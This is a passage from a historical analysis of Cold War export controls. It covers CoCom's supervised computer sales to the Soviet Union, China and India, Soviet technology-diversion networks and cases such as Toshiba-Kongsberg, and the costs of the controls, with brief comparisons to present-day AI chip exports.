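A case from 1978 supports the report's warning that know-how cannot be taken back once it is transferred. The Commerce Department licensed an American company to give the Soviet Union technical data on protective metal coatings, although the Defense Department knew that Soviet officials had first discussed using one of them on high-performance military jets. The licenses did not name a final user, although the Commerce Department's rules required one. In January 1980 the government suspended the licenses and then revoked them, using essentially the same information it had when it approved them. GAO found that the company had handed over all the data by then.

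The report's most far-reaching argument is that running computers in ordinary civil use teaches people to program and to manage large, complex systems, and that the state can later move those people to military projects. The report calls this "cultural" preparedness and says that safeguards cannot affect it. A resident engineer can log every job on a machine but cannot stop the people who run those jobs from taking their skills elsewhere. The same argument would apply to engineers who learn to train AI models on imported chips in a civil data center.

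*Hard Then, Harder Now* says that the report called for controls even on commercial computers for this reason. The report does not go quite that far. It uses the argument to show the limits of safeguards, and it does not recommend a general ban on civil computers, which would be hard to reconcile with its proposal to free most product sales. But the argument has no obvious limit, since almost any modern industry trains people whom an army could use.

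### From a shorter list to a longer one

The report's ideas soon became policy. In 1977 the Defense Department defined critical technology as unpublished technical data that could significantly help an adversary's military, whether or not its declared use was military. *Regulation of Critical Technologies under the Export Administration Act of 1979* (Overly, 1985) reproduces this definition and describes how Congress adopted the report's approach in the 1979 act.

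The task force had complained that the American control list was "still too long" and wanted to shorten CoCom's list drastically. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the task force's approach had the opposite effect. The Pentagon drew up a list of militarily critical technologies in fifteen broad areas, including software, sensors and computer networking. Officials can often tell whether a particular truck has a military buyer, but skill in software design has no single user. Once officials tried to control skills, they had less reason to leave anything out. A longer list gave officials more applications to review and required allies to give up more trade, which made the allies less willing to cooperate.

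Know-how is also harder to police than machines, because people can pass it on in a conversation or a training course. The task force admitted that American consultants and foreign students might share controlled technology without knowing that the law covered it. Some CoCom members had no legal power to control technical data. Controlling know-how therefore required new laws in allied countries that were already losing interest in the old controls.

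OTA's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), a study for Congress, also reports the objection by supporters of trade that strict controls cannot work when other countries sell comparable technology. Defenders of the existing system replied that it only had to make important technology slower and more expensive to get. That standard is reasonable, but it doesn't justify controlling goods that are on sale everywhere. As American policy tightened after the invasion of Afghanistan, the Pentagon insisted on keeping controls on personal computers, even though, as the Economist pointed out, anybody could buy them "at a thousand different places".

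## 1969 to 1989: computers sold under supervision

Until 1971 CoCom's members kept large computers under a strict embargo. They then began selling a few to communist countries, on condition that Western staff could check how the buyers used them. In *Safeguarding Détente*, a history of these sales to the Soviet Union, Daniels (2022) notes that Moscow accepted such inspections in 1971, 15 years before it admitted foreign nuclear inspectors. Moscow wanted the computers badly and could not build any as good.

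These safeguards were mainly a defense against shared use, because a large computer was hard to move.

### The British computers at Serpukhov

The Institute of High Energy Physics at Serpukhov, near Moscow, had the world's largest proton synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. In the late 1960s ICL, Britain's largest computer company, negotiated to sell the institute two 1906A computers. Soviet officials were more interested in the CDC 6600, made by the American company Control Data, which was about five times as fast. In November 1969 the US Atomic Energy Commission produced the first list of safeguards meant to keep the Serpukhov computer from being used for nuclear weapons calculations. American officials could not agree whether the safeguards would work. The United States refused a license for the CDC 6600 in the summer of 1970 and vetoed the ICL sale in CoCom that November.

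The British prime minister, Edward Heath, asked President Nixon to reconsider. The State Department favored a sale with safeguards, while the Defense Department opposed selling such computers at all. In May 1971 Nixon approved the sale, provided that Britain applied the safeguards. According to Hansard (1971), Heath told Parliament that the computers were worth more than £5 million and that the contract would aim to ensure purely peaceful use.

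ICL did the checking itself and kept engineers at the institute. The safeguards cost the company £60,000 to £80,000 a year, or 1 to 2 percent of the price. Daniels describes the sale without mentioning any breach.

The White House's *National Security Decision Memorandum 247* (1974) made the Serpukhov approach general policy. It also ordered a study of which safeguards were effective and affordable, so the government was still unsure of the answer three years after the first sale.

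### How the safeguards worked

Officials first decided how powerful a computer the buyer needed. If the machine seemed too big for its declared job, they could make the seller scale it down. The 1974 memorandum also set general limits for routine sales, which appear in an attachment preserved in the CIA's *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976). The limits were 32 million bits a second of processing and 4.72 million bits (about 590 kilobytes) of main memory. Anything faster needed a separate decision and a "demonstrably peaceful" use.

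The attachment also limited the link to remote terminals to 9,600 bits, or about 1,200 characters, a second. Sending large amounts of data from another site would have been slow. But a weapons calculation can need hours of computing and very little data, so a short program and its results could have passed through easily.

Before a routine sale, the buyer signed a statement promising peaceful use, access for Western representatives and notice of any significant change. After delivery, the seller visited every month, or every quarter for slower machines. Its representative checked that the computer was still in the authorized place and doing the approved work, then reported to the government that had licensed the sale.

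For the largest computers, officials could also require the maker's employees to stay at the site for years to maintain and monitor the machine. Contracts gave Western specialists the right to enter the machine room for a stated period, sometimes as long as ten years.

The seller's reports showed how the buyer had divided up the computer's time. Some buyers also had to supply "core dumps". The term usually means a copy of a computer's memory at one moment, but Daniels uses it for a record of every computation, timed to a fraction of a second. These records went to the American embassy, and intelligence analysts examined them.

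The remaining safeguard was control of spare parts. Large computers broke down often, and contracts limited how many months' supply of parts the buyer could keep. By cutting off the supply, Washington could eventually disable a computer the buyer already had, which most penalties could not do.

| Safeguard | What it could detect or prevent | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on speed and memory | Work too large for the machine | Smaller military jobs, and large ones that could run for longer |
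| Resident staff | Removal of the machine, changes to it, unfamiliar users | Military work by approved users under a civil description |
| Access and regular visits | Removal, or an obvious change of use | Anything done and cleared away between visits |
| Usage reports | Large amounts of unexplained computing time | Small jobs, and false entries |
| Core dumps | Programs or data that an analyst could recognize as military | Military programs that closely resemble civil ones, and anything left out of the record |
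| Control of spare parts | Long-term use after a cutoff | Work finished before the parts ran out |

Suppose a supervised computer runs for 600 hours a month and weapons designers secretly use it for six. A monthly report would be unlikely to reveal the use of 1 percent of the computer's time. But the designers may gain little from it, because they could do the same work on a Soviet computer. By the official measure of speed, the British installation at Serpukhov was rated at 44 million bits a second and the BESM-6, the largest Soviet computer, at 13 million. Six hours at Serpukhov equaled about 20 hours on a BESM-6, which a high-priority weapons program could probably have obtained. Some American critics worried about secret runs as short as a tenth of a second, which would have taken a BESM-6 about a third of a second.

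This reasoning fails if a calculation needed more memory than any Soviet computer had, or if the designers needed the answer quickly. It also weakens as the gap between imported and domestic machines grows, because each stolen hour on an imported machine then replaces more hours on a domestic one.

### Control Data's Cyber 76

By 1975 the terms had become stricter. The computers for the Kama River truck plant and the airline Aeroflot came with resident engineers for three years and access at all times. Monthly inspections were to continue indefinitely. Britain and the United States revised the Serpukhov safeguards to match.

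Control Data offered even more when it tried to sell Moscow a $13 million Cyber 76, declared to be for a worldwide weather-forecasting system sponsored by the United Nations. According to Time, the company promised that its own technicians would look after the computer and that its programming would raise an alarm if anyone tried to change its task. The alarm came closer to on-chip verification than anything else in these proposals, but it was never tried in Moscow. President Carter at first favored the sale but changed his mind, and the Commerce Department refused the license in 1977.

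Defense Department scientists were alarmed because the Pentagon and the National Security Agency used an earlier model, the Cyber 74, to break codes, interpret satellite data and track Russian submarines. Even a small chance that the safeguards would fail mattered, because misuse of a machine this capable could do serious damage.

The safeguards also did little to stop Soviet engineers from learning from the machine. Bohdan Szuprowicz, a consultant on Soviet computing, told Time that Moscow seemed to be buying single examples of the most advanced Western computers it could get, to use as models for its own. Resident staff might notice someone taking the computer apart, but they could hardly object to engineers studying its manuals and running its software. The Bucy report had made a similar point about skills the year before.

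Some sales were refused for reasons other than doubts about safeguards. Time's *Is trade a good weapon?* reports that in 1978 Carter canceled the sale of a $6.8 million Sperry Rand computer to Tass, the Soviet news agency, after Soviet courts had sentenced several dissidents. Wallerstein and Snyder write that after the invasion of Afghanistan, CoCom's members agreed to stop proposing exceptions for the Soviet Union.

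### Computers for Chinese oil exploration

China refused the inspections that the Soviet Union had accepted. In September 1975 the United States turned down a sale to China of the Burroughs B-7700, a powerful computer. Gong (2025), in *Computers for China*, explains that a machine with so many possible uses needed strict on-site safeguards, which China would not allow.

A Cyber 172 was about as sophisticated but seemed easier to approve, because its only declared use was processing seismic data to find offshore oil. Control Data's French subsidiary and a French oil firm had agreed in 1974 to sell it to a Chinese state trading company for $6.7 million. The Chinese side resisted the usual conditions. The State Department accepted a letter in place of a formal end-user statement, and Control Data proposed sending one technician for 18 months, with possible visits afterwards. China agreed in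 principle but did not give the technician unrestricted access to the computer.

In October 1976 President Ford approved the sale. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, recorded in the CIA file that the terms did not meet the government's own safeguards requirements. The secretary of state had concluded that the sale served American foreign policy, and the secretary of defense had concluded that, under its special conditions, it would not add significantly to China's military strength. Mao Zedong had died a month earlier, and senior officials described the approval as a gesture of support for his successor.

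Politics had therefore weakened the safeguards before the computer left the factory. Romania also wanted a large Cyber computer for oil exploration, but neither the Commerce Department nor the State Department would support the sale, according to Phenomenal World (2021).

Control Data did not deliver the Cyber 172 until September 1979. Gong mentions no breach, but the history ends in 1980. If the technician started work at delivery, the 18 months would have run into 1981.

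When Carter met Deng Xiaoping in January 1979, he proposed instead that China lease advanced computers for long periods, and Deng found this acceptable. A lease might have given the owner a legal claim to a misused computer, but recovering it would still have required China's cooperation.

### The Cray sold to India

India wanted a supercomputer from the American company Cray to forecast the monsoon. It had a strong civil case, because a supercomputer could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful machines took more than 150 hours, by which time most of the forecast period would have passed. But the same computer could help design nuclear weapons, and American officials also feared that its technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier.

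In December 1986, after a year of deadlock, the United States and India tentatively agreed on safeguards. The terms were secret, but the Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reports a widespread belief that Washington had dropped its demands for American operators and surprise inspections, which India considered an infringement of its sovereignty.

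The final deal, in October 1987, also limited the computer's power. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reports that India accepted a $20 million X-MP/14, with one processor, instead of the two-processor X-MP/24 it had wanted. An Indian minister told the upper house of parliament that both models used identical processors (Rajya Sabha, 1987), so in principle a job that took the larger computer a day might take the smaller one about two days. The limit would have slowed a military user but ruled out few kinds of work.

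The computer went to a weather-forecasting center in New Delhi. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) says it remained under "direct US security" until 1994. The terms may have been stricter than the 1986 reports suggested, or Americans may have controlled access while Indians operated the machine.

These controls apparently stopped at least one attempt at military use. In May 1992 the Times of India reported that engineers had asked to use the Cray for urgent calculations on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, but had to leave without using it. Auerbach (1993) wrote in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* that Cray officials cited the article as proof that safeguards worked.

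Cray had an interest in defending the sale, but the story came from Indian newspapers, which were complaining about American high-handedness and had no obvious reason to help the company. It is the best evidence in any of these cases that supervision prevented military work, and it also shows that Indian weapons engineers wanted the computer. But these engineers asked openly, and someone who described a missile calculation as weather research would have been harder to stop.

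### No breach found

The histories and official papers on Serpukhov, the Chinese Cyber and the Indian Cray describe no proven misuse. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the checks were to catch misuse. Suppose an observer initially sees a 50 percent chance that a buyer misused its computer. If the checks would have caught misuse 80 percent of the time, a clean record lowers that chance to about 17 percent. If they would have caught it only 10 percent of the time, the chance falls only to about 47 percent.

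Nobody knows the true rates. The resident engineers at Serpukhov must have had a better chance of noticing misuse than a lone technician in China without free access. But even at Serpukhov the seller was checking on its own customer, which the Bucy report had objected to.

Supervised computers were unusual among exports because someone at least knew where they were. For ordinary exports, a lack of detected diversion was weak evidence that none had occurred. According to a Commerce Department study in the CIA file, the department's investigators had "no major and systematic means" of uncovering deliberate diversion. In fiscal year 1975, three employees reviewed 2,324 intelligence reports, and the government made 76 post-shipment checks. Galeev and Sastry argue that CoCom often failed because it could not track goods after they left the manufacturer.

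### The dispute over whether checks worked

The State Department generally thought that safeguards made some sales safe enough, while the Pentagon usually did not. Their disagreement was partly about how much risk to accept for better relations with the buyer, a question inspections could not settle. The Pentagon's position could also change, as it did over the Chinese sale.

A secret summary released by the CIA shows that most American agencies wanted to bar citizens of the countries under CoCom controls from using even supercomputers that the US government owned and operated. The Department of Energy and the White House science office disagreed and thought the factual case for a ban was poorly developed.

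The makers wanted the sales but disliked the supervision they required. As in the Kama sale, they were uneasy about asking resident employees "to engage in surveillance". They also had to pay for the checks. In CoCom, the German delegate estimated that each visit to a computer worth 4 million marks would cost 3,000 marks, so monthly visits for five years would cost 180,000 marks, or 4.5 percent of the price. The British delegate calculated that quarterly visits over ten years would wipe out the profit on a sale. Washington replied that safeguards were "not a cost issue but a security issue", and thought both delegates had exaggerated.

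Cray acknowledged the limits of supervision when it later sold a computer to Israel. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* reports that Cray's staff would have access to the machine at all times, but would not watch it constantly and could not disable it if someone misused it. The company said Washington would learn of any large, suspicious calculation and could ask Israel for a copy. That would help uncover misuse, but only after the calculation was finished.

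### Why supervision suited a few large machines

Large computers in the 1970s needed regular repairs, which gave the maker's engineers an ordinary reason to be in the machine room and the buyer a reason to let them in. Sales were also few enough for officials to negotiate each one separately.

The high price of each computer made the visits easier to afford. If the German delegate's 180,000 marks had been spent supervising a machine worth 400,000 marks instead of 4 million, supervision would have cost 45 percent of the machine's price. This helps explain why the rules for smaller computers required fewer visits.

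The AI chips licensed for China only partly fit this pattern. Engineers could live at a large data center as they did at Serpukhov. But a buyer with thousands of identical chips can set some aside as spares, so rationing parts would give the maker much less power over the buyer.

Supervision also depended on the buyer having no better alternative. India agreed to buy a second Cray, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but withdrew in December 1992 after American officials had argued about safeguards for two years. By then Indian engineers had built their own supercomputer, the Param, by linking as many as 256 small, readily available computers. Auerbach reports that the latest version was 28 times as powerful as the undelivered Cray. Such comparisons can overstate the performance of linked computers, because many calculations do not divide neatly among processors, but 14 buyers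 had already ordered a Param.

A Cray representative complained that Washington had created a competitor. Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against the spread of nuclear weapons, thought that forcing India to build its own computer, the Param, vindicated the policy of making a Cray hard to buy. The Param had taken about three years and $10 million to develop, and India could use it in its nuclear program without restriction.

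## 1977 to 1991: diversion and the tightening of CoCom

Throughout the 1970s, the Soviet government ran a large organization to obtain, without permission, Western machines that it could not get under supervision. Western governments did not discover how large the organization was until 1981.

### How the Soviet state placed its orders

Many of the orders began with weapons designers. A design bureau that wanted a Western machine, blueprint or test instrument sent a request to the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated all Soviet weapons development. The commission decided how much to spend and which agencies should look for the item. By the early 1980s the commission was issuing more than 3,500 requests a year and setting aside about half a billion rubles a year to fill them, according to *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (Office of the Secretary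 of Defense, 1985). It approved more than 200,000 rubles, or about $560,000, for research papers on American missile defense.

The main collectors were the KGB, the military intelligence service (GRU) and the intelligence services of Eastern Europe. Directorate T did this work for the KGB, with about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad. Weiss's *The Farewell Dossier* traces the directorate to 1970, when Soviet leaders recognized how far their industry lagged. Détente then gave its officers new opportunities to travel. Weiss, who worked on technology policy at the White House, recalls a Soviet agricultural delegation of 100 people, about a third of whom were known or suspected intelligence officers.

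The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) explains that the Soviet State Committee for Science and Technology allocated scarce foreign currency for legal purchases. When the committee could not get something legally, it asked the intelligence services to get it secretly. It could therefore respond to a refused license by asking the KGB to obtain the item.

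The commission mostly wanted single items that Soviet engineers could study and copy. A second program, run by the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services, bought equipment in quantity for production lines. In about ten years it acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment, some of which were not subject to export controls. Independent traders usually helped, for a fee or commission. American officials identified more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that had taken part. The manufacturers rarely knew where their machines were going.

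### The Farewell documents

Before 1981 only a few American officials suspected an organized program. Weiss, one of them, recalls that intelligence agencies declined to look into it because they had no evidence. The evidence came from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel and engineer who evaluated what Directorate T collected. He photographed 4,000 documents for French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981.

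The American government released its findings in stages. Congress received a general account in May 1982. Congressional Research Service (1982) describes a program that gave top priority to military industry and major attention to the civil industries that supported it. The 1985 paper, which was unsigned, added detailed figures. The CIA's Robert Gates hinted at his agency's part in it when he told the recipient of a letter that the "graphics and style" might look familiar (*Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*).

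For the five years from 1976 to 1980, the paper gives these results for the commission's program:

- Collectors fully satisfied more than 3,500 requests.
- They obtained more than 30,000 pieces of hardware, of which Soviet engineers used about half to improve military equipment.
- They obtained over 400,000 technical documents, of which engineers used about a fifth.
- Soviet ministries reported saving 1.4 billion rubles in research costs.

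Weiss puts the share of requests filled at two-thirds to three-quarters, while the 1985 paper puts it at about one-third a year. These figures could both be right if unfilled requests stayed open. Collectors who met a third of the open requests each year would have met 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 percent, of any one year's requests after three years.

The commission set aside about 2.5 billion rubles for the program over the same five years, or half a billion a year, well above the 1.4 billion it recorded as saved. The comparison is rough, because the commission may not have spent the whole reserve, the savings probably left out capital costs, and Soviet managers habitually exaggerated savings. But the program's main value was probably the time it saved. Soviet officials estimated that documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter had saved them some five years of development.

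Stolen technology could also help the army indirectly. A 1983 intelligence estimate, found in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, concluded that using Western technology made military programs cheaper and so freed domestic resources. This resembles displacement, except that the imports were themselves military.

Export controls could have stopped only part of this. About 90 percent of the documents were unclassified, and most of those were under no restriction. The National Academies panel report *Balancing the National Interest* (1987) states that about 70 percent of what the Soviet Union targeted and acquired was under some form of export control. The 1985 paper applies a similar figure only to the acquisitions that Soviet officials considered most important, and it counts classified material as well as controlled exports. The narrower claim is more plausible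 because so many of the documents were public.

Drawing on Soviet archives, Galeev and Sastry report that ministries and intelligence departments often competed for the same machine and bid up its price. A truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursued the same IBM computer. American officials, by contrast, describe the collection effort as massive and well coordinated.

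The Farewell documents named more than 200 Directorate T officers in the West. Western governments expelled or exposed about 200 officers and their sources, and Weiss writes that the directorate's operations in Europe collapsed. The 1985 paper reports only a harder environment for Soviet intelligence, with a list of requests still growing by about 15 percent a year.

Weiss also proposed letting the KGB obtain goods that American intelligence had altered to fail later. He argued that the plan would work even if it leaked, since Soviet engineers would then distrust everything the KGB brought them. By his account, faulty chips went into Soviet military equipment and flawed turbines into a gas pipeline, and Moscow never detected the scheme. His claim of great success deserves some caution because the idea was his own.

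### Bruchhausen's semiconductor equipment

Werner Bruchhausen, a West German engineer, founded four companies in Southern California in 1974 to trade in advanced electronics. *Werner Bruchhausen (born 1939)* reproduces a summary of the business by Fred Asselin, a Senate investigator. Between 1977 and 1980 the group bought more than $10.5 million of equipment and sent over 300 shipments of controlled goods abroad without proper licenses. Most of the shipments went to related companies in West Germany, and from there through another country to the Soviet bloc.

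The goods included microwave receivers and machines for testing memory chips. Customs officers traced one of the testers, made by Fairchild's Xincom, to a Hungarian company and three to a buyer in East Germany. The Military-Industrial Commission had requested a tester of the same make. The 1985 paper reports that Soviet engineers obtained one and copied its design, saving several hundred person-years of work, but does not identify the supplier.

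Bruchhausen's agents told American manufacturers that the equipment would stay in the United States. Their export papers described computers and military communications equipment as "electrical" goods or meters, according to the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Bruchhausen* (1992). They did not apply for export licenses, so no licensing official assessed a buyer or a use. American customs let the shipments out, and West German officials did not notice them passing through. Hans-Jürgen Koenig, who had managed one of the German companies, told investigators that its executives thought goods in transit did not need a German license, though he doubted this himself.

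Koenig also described a meeting in London in February 1980, soon after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The group wanted to know whether tougher American controls would force it to change its methods. Its manager in California said he had seen no increase in enforcement and no reason to change anything.

By April 1981 the Commerce Department knew enough to bar Bruchhausen and two associates from all American exports, according to an exhibit in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Transfer of United States High Technology to the Soviet Union* (1982). That June a German and an American customs agent obtained sales papers showing that some receivers, supposedly for Yugoslavia's defense ministry, had gone straight to Moscow. Koenig's interviews the same month showed how the companies were connected.

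A grand jury indicted Bruchhausen in August 1981, but British authorities did not catch him until May 1985. The Los Angeles Times' *Techno-Bandit Gets 15 Years for Illegal Exports to Soviet Bloc* reports that he was sentenced in 1987 to 15 years in prison and fined $15,000. The prosecutor called the damage to American security "incalculable". His lawyer replied that the Soviet Union would not catch up even if it had the blueprints to everything in America.

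In 1992 the Ninth Circuit threw out his convictions. Prosecutors had charged him with wire fraud, which requires depriving somebody of property. The manufacturers had received the full price, and the judges held that a seller's interest in where its products end up is not property. The court did not decide whether he could be punished under other laws.

### The VAX computers

Richard Mueller, another West German trader, had been supplying the Soviet bloc since the early 1970s and at one time controlled more than 75 firms. The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimates that between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chipmaking equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars.

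In late 1983 Mueller tried to send the Soviet Union seven large VAX computers from the American company Digital Equipment. Soviet engineers wanted them for designing chips. The declared buyers were his own dummy firms in South Africa and West Germany, so the false statement was about who would use the computers, and the American authorities let them leave. Sweden and West Germany seized much of the equipment on its way east.

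Mueller's immediate penalty was the loss of the goods. In 1985 he was still a fugitive from the United States and West Germany. Galeev and Sastry list the VAX case among those that directly helped Soviet missile and aircraft design, but a seized computer could not have done so. Any help Mueller gave Soviet designers came mainly from his earlier deliveries and whatever part of this shipment got through.

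American controls failed when the computers left the country, and Sweden, which was outside CoCom, helped to make good the failure.

### The Toshiba and Kongsberg milling machines

The most notorious case involved advanced milling machines for shaping ship propellers. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold them to the Soviet Union through the trading house Itochu. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the machines' computer controls. Galeev and Sastry write that the suppliers continued to adjust the software at the Soviet site between 1982 and 1984.

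The sellers shipped these goods directly rather than through a third country. Japan's trade ministry recorded the machines as an older model that CoCom did not restrict, and Norway's listed the controls as spare parts for a civilian facility. Both governments accepted false descriptions of goods whose sale CoCom had forbidden.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* dates the discovery to 1987, when American analysts noticed unusually advanced propellers on Soviet submarines and investigators traced the machines. But Kazuo Kumagai, who had worked for a small Japanese trading firm involved in the sale, had written to warn CoCom in late 1985. Japan's trade ministry questioned Toshiba Machine and at first accepted its denial.

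A Tokyo court later gave two of the company's employees suspended prison sentences and fined the company 2 million yen, a tiny fraction of the sale's value. The American reaction was much harsher. The trade act that Congress passed in 1988 barred imports from Toshiba Machine and from Kongsberg's trading company for three years. It also barred their parent companies from selling to the US government for the same period, with some exceptions. Galeev and Sastry describe a complete ban on Toshiba imports, which overstates the sanctions. They attribute the severity of the reaction partly to American anxiety about competition from Japanese industry.

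*Hard Then, Harder Now* credits the machines with making Soviet submarines quieter, as do Galeev and Sastry. The machines probably helped, because a more accurately shaped propeller makes less noise. But they arrived too late to explain why the Victor III submarines, which entered service in the late 1970s, were quieter than earlier Soviet boats. A better propeller also doesn't reduce the noise from pumps, gears and turbines. The Soviet Union was working on the wider problem too. The Office of the Secretary of Defense lists two kinds of Western sound-measuring instrument that Soviet collectors obtained for quieting submarines.

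The machines could therefore have improved the submarines built from the mid-1980s onward, and perhaps let Soviet yards make good propellers faster, but they did not start the trend. The 1987 panel of the National Academies warned that intelligence officials could only rarely say without reservation that Western technology had contributed substantially to a Soviet weapon. The officials were most confident when they found a Western component, or a copy of one, inside the weapon, but a milling machine leaves no such part in a submarine.

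### Which controls would have stopped these sales

| Case | Route | Country-wide ban | End-use condition | Location check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruchhausen | False end user, then third countries | Already the practice; customs missed the goods | None applied, because nobody asked for a license | Useful only if it also covered goods sold inside the United States |
| VAX | False end user in a third country | Already the practice; it worked only where customs acted | A visit to the declared buyer might have exposed a dummy firm | Could have shown the computers leaving, if the alarm came in time |
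| Toshiba and Kongsberg | Allied licensing failure | A ban on every model would have made the false description useless | Would have depended on access to a Soviet shipyard | Little use, since the sellers knew where the machines were |

CoCom already forbade most of these sales, or allowed them only by exception, and traders and companies evaded the controls. The cases therefore provide little evidence about whether a Soviet buyer would keep a promise of civil use. Bruchhausen and Mueller never asked a government to approve a sale to the Soviet bloc, and an end-use condition binds only a buyer who applies for a license.

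A wider ban would have helped most in the Toshiba case. CoCom forbade advanced milling machines but allowed simpler ones, so a company could export a forbidden machine by labeling it as a permitted model. If Japan had refused to sell the Soviet Union any milling machines, officials would not have needed to tell one model from another, but Japan would also have lost all its sales of harmless machines.

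A location check would have been most useful against Bruchhausen, whose business depended on hiding where the equipment went. An inspector would have had no reason to visit, since on paper the testers were still in California. A device that reported its own position could have revealed the move, but only if manufacturers had also fitted it to machines sold to American customers. The falsehood about the propeller machines concerned what they were rather than where they were, and the suppliers' own technicians were working on them in the Soviet Union.

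These are also only the cases that investigators uncovered, so they cannot show what share of controlled goods leaked, or whether banned goods leaked more than licensed ones.

### Tougher enforcement

The United States had begun to tighten its policy before most of the evidence was available. After the invasion of Afghanistan, CoCom's members halted exceptions for the Soviet Union, and President Carter canceled several computer sales and stopped equipment bound for the Kama River truck plant. According to the Senate hearing record, the Commerce Department announced in January 1980 that it had denied more than $1 billion in export licenses for the Soviet Union. The Heritage Foundation's *Strategic Trade with Moscow* points out that the embargo at first suspended existing licenses instead of revoking them, which made it easier to reverse.

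Soviet factories still needed the goods they could no longer buy legally. Before 1980 the Soviet Union openly bought hundreds of tons of the purified silicon used to make chips. After Western governments restricted it, Soviet buyers continued to get it through diversion, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The restriction presumably raised the price and reduced the supply, but officials could no longer see who was buying.

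Refusing licenses therefore had to come with better enforcement. At the Senate hearings of May 1982, Sam Nunn, whose staff had led the investigation, said that successive administrations had devoted too little attention and money to enforcing export controls. By then the US Customs Service was randomly checking outgoing shipments under Operation Exodus. The National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* describes this program and the penalties for violating the controls. By the mid-1980s an individual could go to prison for ten years for each willful violation, and a company could face a fine of up to five times the value of the goods or $1 million, whichever was greater.

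The 1987 panel found evidence that American companies were obeying the rules more carefully, but it could not tell whether deliberate diversion had fallen, because a rise in seizures may result from either more smuggling or better inspectors.

The United States also pressed other governments. Its license requirement for resales of American goods extended to some foreign products made with American technical data. This affected Switzerland, Sweden, Austria, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore in particular, since they were outside CoCom and had no comparable controls. In 1985 Congress added an incentive by letting a country that agreed to restrictions like CoCom's get American goods on the same easier terms as a CoCom member.

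CoCom's members agreed to encourage non-members to adopt such controls, and the United States reached agreements or understandings with several, including Austria, Switzerland and Sweden. None came close to what Washington had wanted. The panel objected especially to agreements that covered only goods of American origin, because a neutral country could still sell the Soviet Union its own versions of those goods, so the American manufacturer lost the customer and the Soviet Union still got the technology.

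### The cost of the controls

The panel supported export controls and did not dispute the Soviet threat, but it thought the United States was "overcorrecting". It estimated that 40 percent of American exports of nonmilitary manufactured goods in 1985, worth about $62 billion, needed a license approved in advance by officials.

Very little of this work concerned sales to the Soviet bloc. In a sample of 1,618 applications, the panel's consultants found that 90 percent of requests for individual licenses were for exports to non-communist countries. A third of those involved goods so ordinary that members could sell them even to the Soviet bloc without asking CoCom. About 13 percent were for very sensitive items. Officials received 122,606 applications in 1985, which left them little time for the few that mattered most. About 5 percent, or some 6,000 applications in one year, took more than 100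 days.

The panel also surveyed 170 companies that accounted for about 28 percent of American high-technology sales abroad. In the previous year, 52 percent had lost sales primarily because of export controls, and 38 percent had existing customers who said they would prefer a non-American supplier. Companies had an interest in blaming the government, and the panel acknowledged that American products were becoming less competitive for other reasons. It had stronger evidence that controls other countries did not share had cost makers of analytical instruments about 10 percent of the value of their exports.

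Lost sales could weaken the controls. Foreign customers who gave up on American suppliers bought from their competitors, which then had more money to develop the same technology. If those competitors were outside CoCom, the Soviet Union gained another potential source for it.

The panel blamed the breadth of the controls partly on the way officials maintained the list. Congress had told them to remove items that the Soviet bloc could buy elsewhere, but it set no deadline for their investigations. The Defense Department could in practice veto removals. The panel thought it impractical to control some goods that sold in large numbers, such as ordinary personal computers and memory chips. It also found that the Bucy report's tests for choosing what to control were sound in theory but not always easy for officials to apply.

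The panel wanted a shorter list that all the members enforced equally. Members could then trade with one another without licenses, and the United States could stop policing resales from allied countries, a practice the panel thought was damaging trust. The plan relied on each ally to guard its own exports, but the panel said some were not doing enough. The Toshiba scandal broke the same year and made that weakness hard to ignore.

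CoCom shortened its industrial list only when the threat receded. In June 1990, after the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell, it agreed to replace the list with a much smaller "core list", which took effect in September 1991.

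## How far CoCom held back Soviet computing and weapons

CoCom's members disbanded it in 1994, more than two years after the Soviet Union broke up. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which followed in 1996, is much looser. It keeps a common list of sensitive goods, but it names no target country, lets each member decide what to sell, and includes Russia.

The West still led in computing and most military technology when the Cold War ended. How much credit CoCom deserves depends on how large that lead was and how much of it the controls produced.

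### Estimates of the lead

*Hard Then, Harder Now*, by the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, quotes a 1978 estimate for electronics by Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export controls. The most detailed figures come from the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), a secret report that assessed each kind of equipment separately.

| Date of estimate | Source | What it covers | Western or American lead |
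|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Mountain | Electronics | 2 to 5 years |
| 1983 | CIA | Technology available for future weapons | About 5 years, but up to 15 in parts of computing |
| March 1985 | CIA | Memory chips | 3 to 5 years |
| | | Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years |
| | | Mainframe computers | 7 to 8 years |
| | | Large software systems | 5 to 10 years |
| | | High-performance magnetic disks | About 10 years |
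| September 1985 | Office of the Secretary of Defense | Microelectronics | 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s, 4 to 6 by 1985 |
| 1987 | National Academies | Most dual-use technology | 5 to 10 years |

These figures do not form a series, probably because Mountain and the Pentagon paper of 1985 used "lead" in different senses. If the figures were comparable, Soviet industry would have gained at least five years on the United States between the mid-1970s and 1978, then little or nothing more by 1985. Controls had also contributed to the lead Mountain described, so that figure does not isolate their effect.

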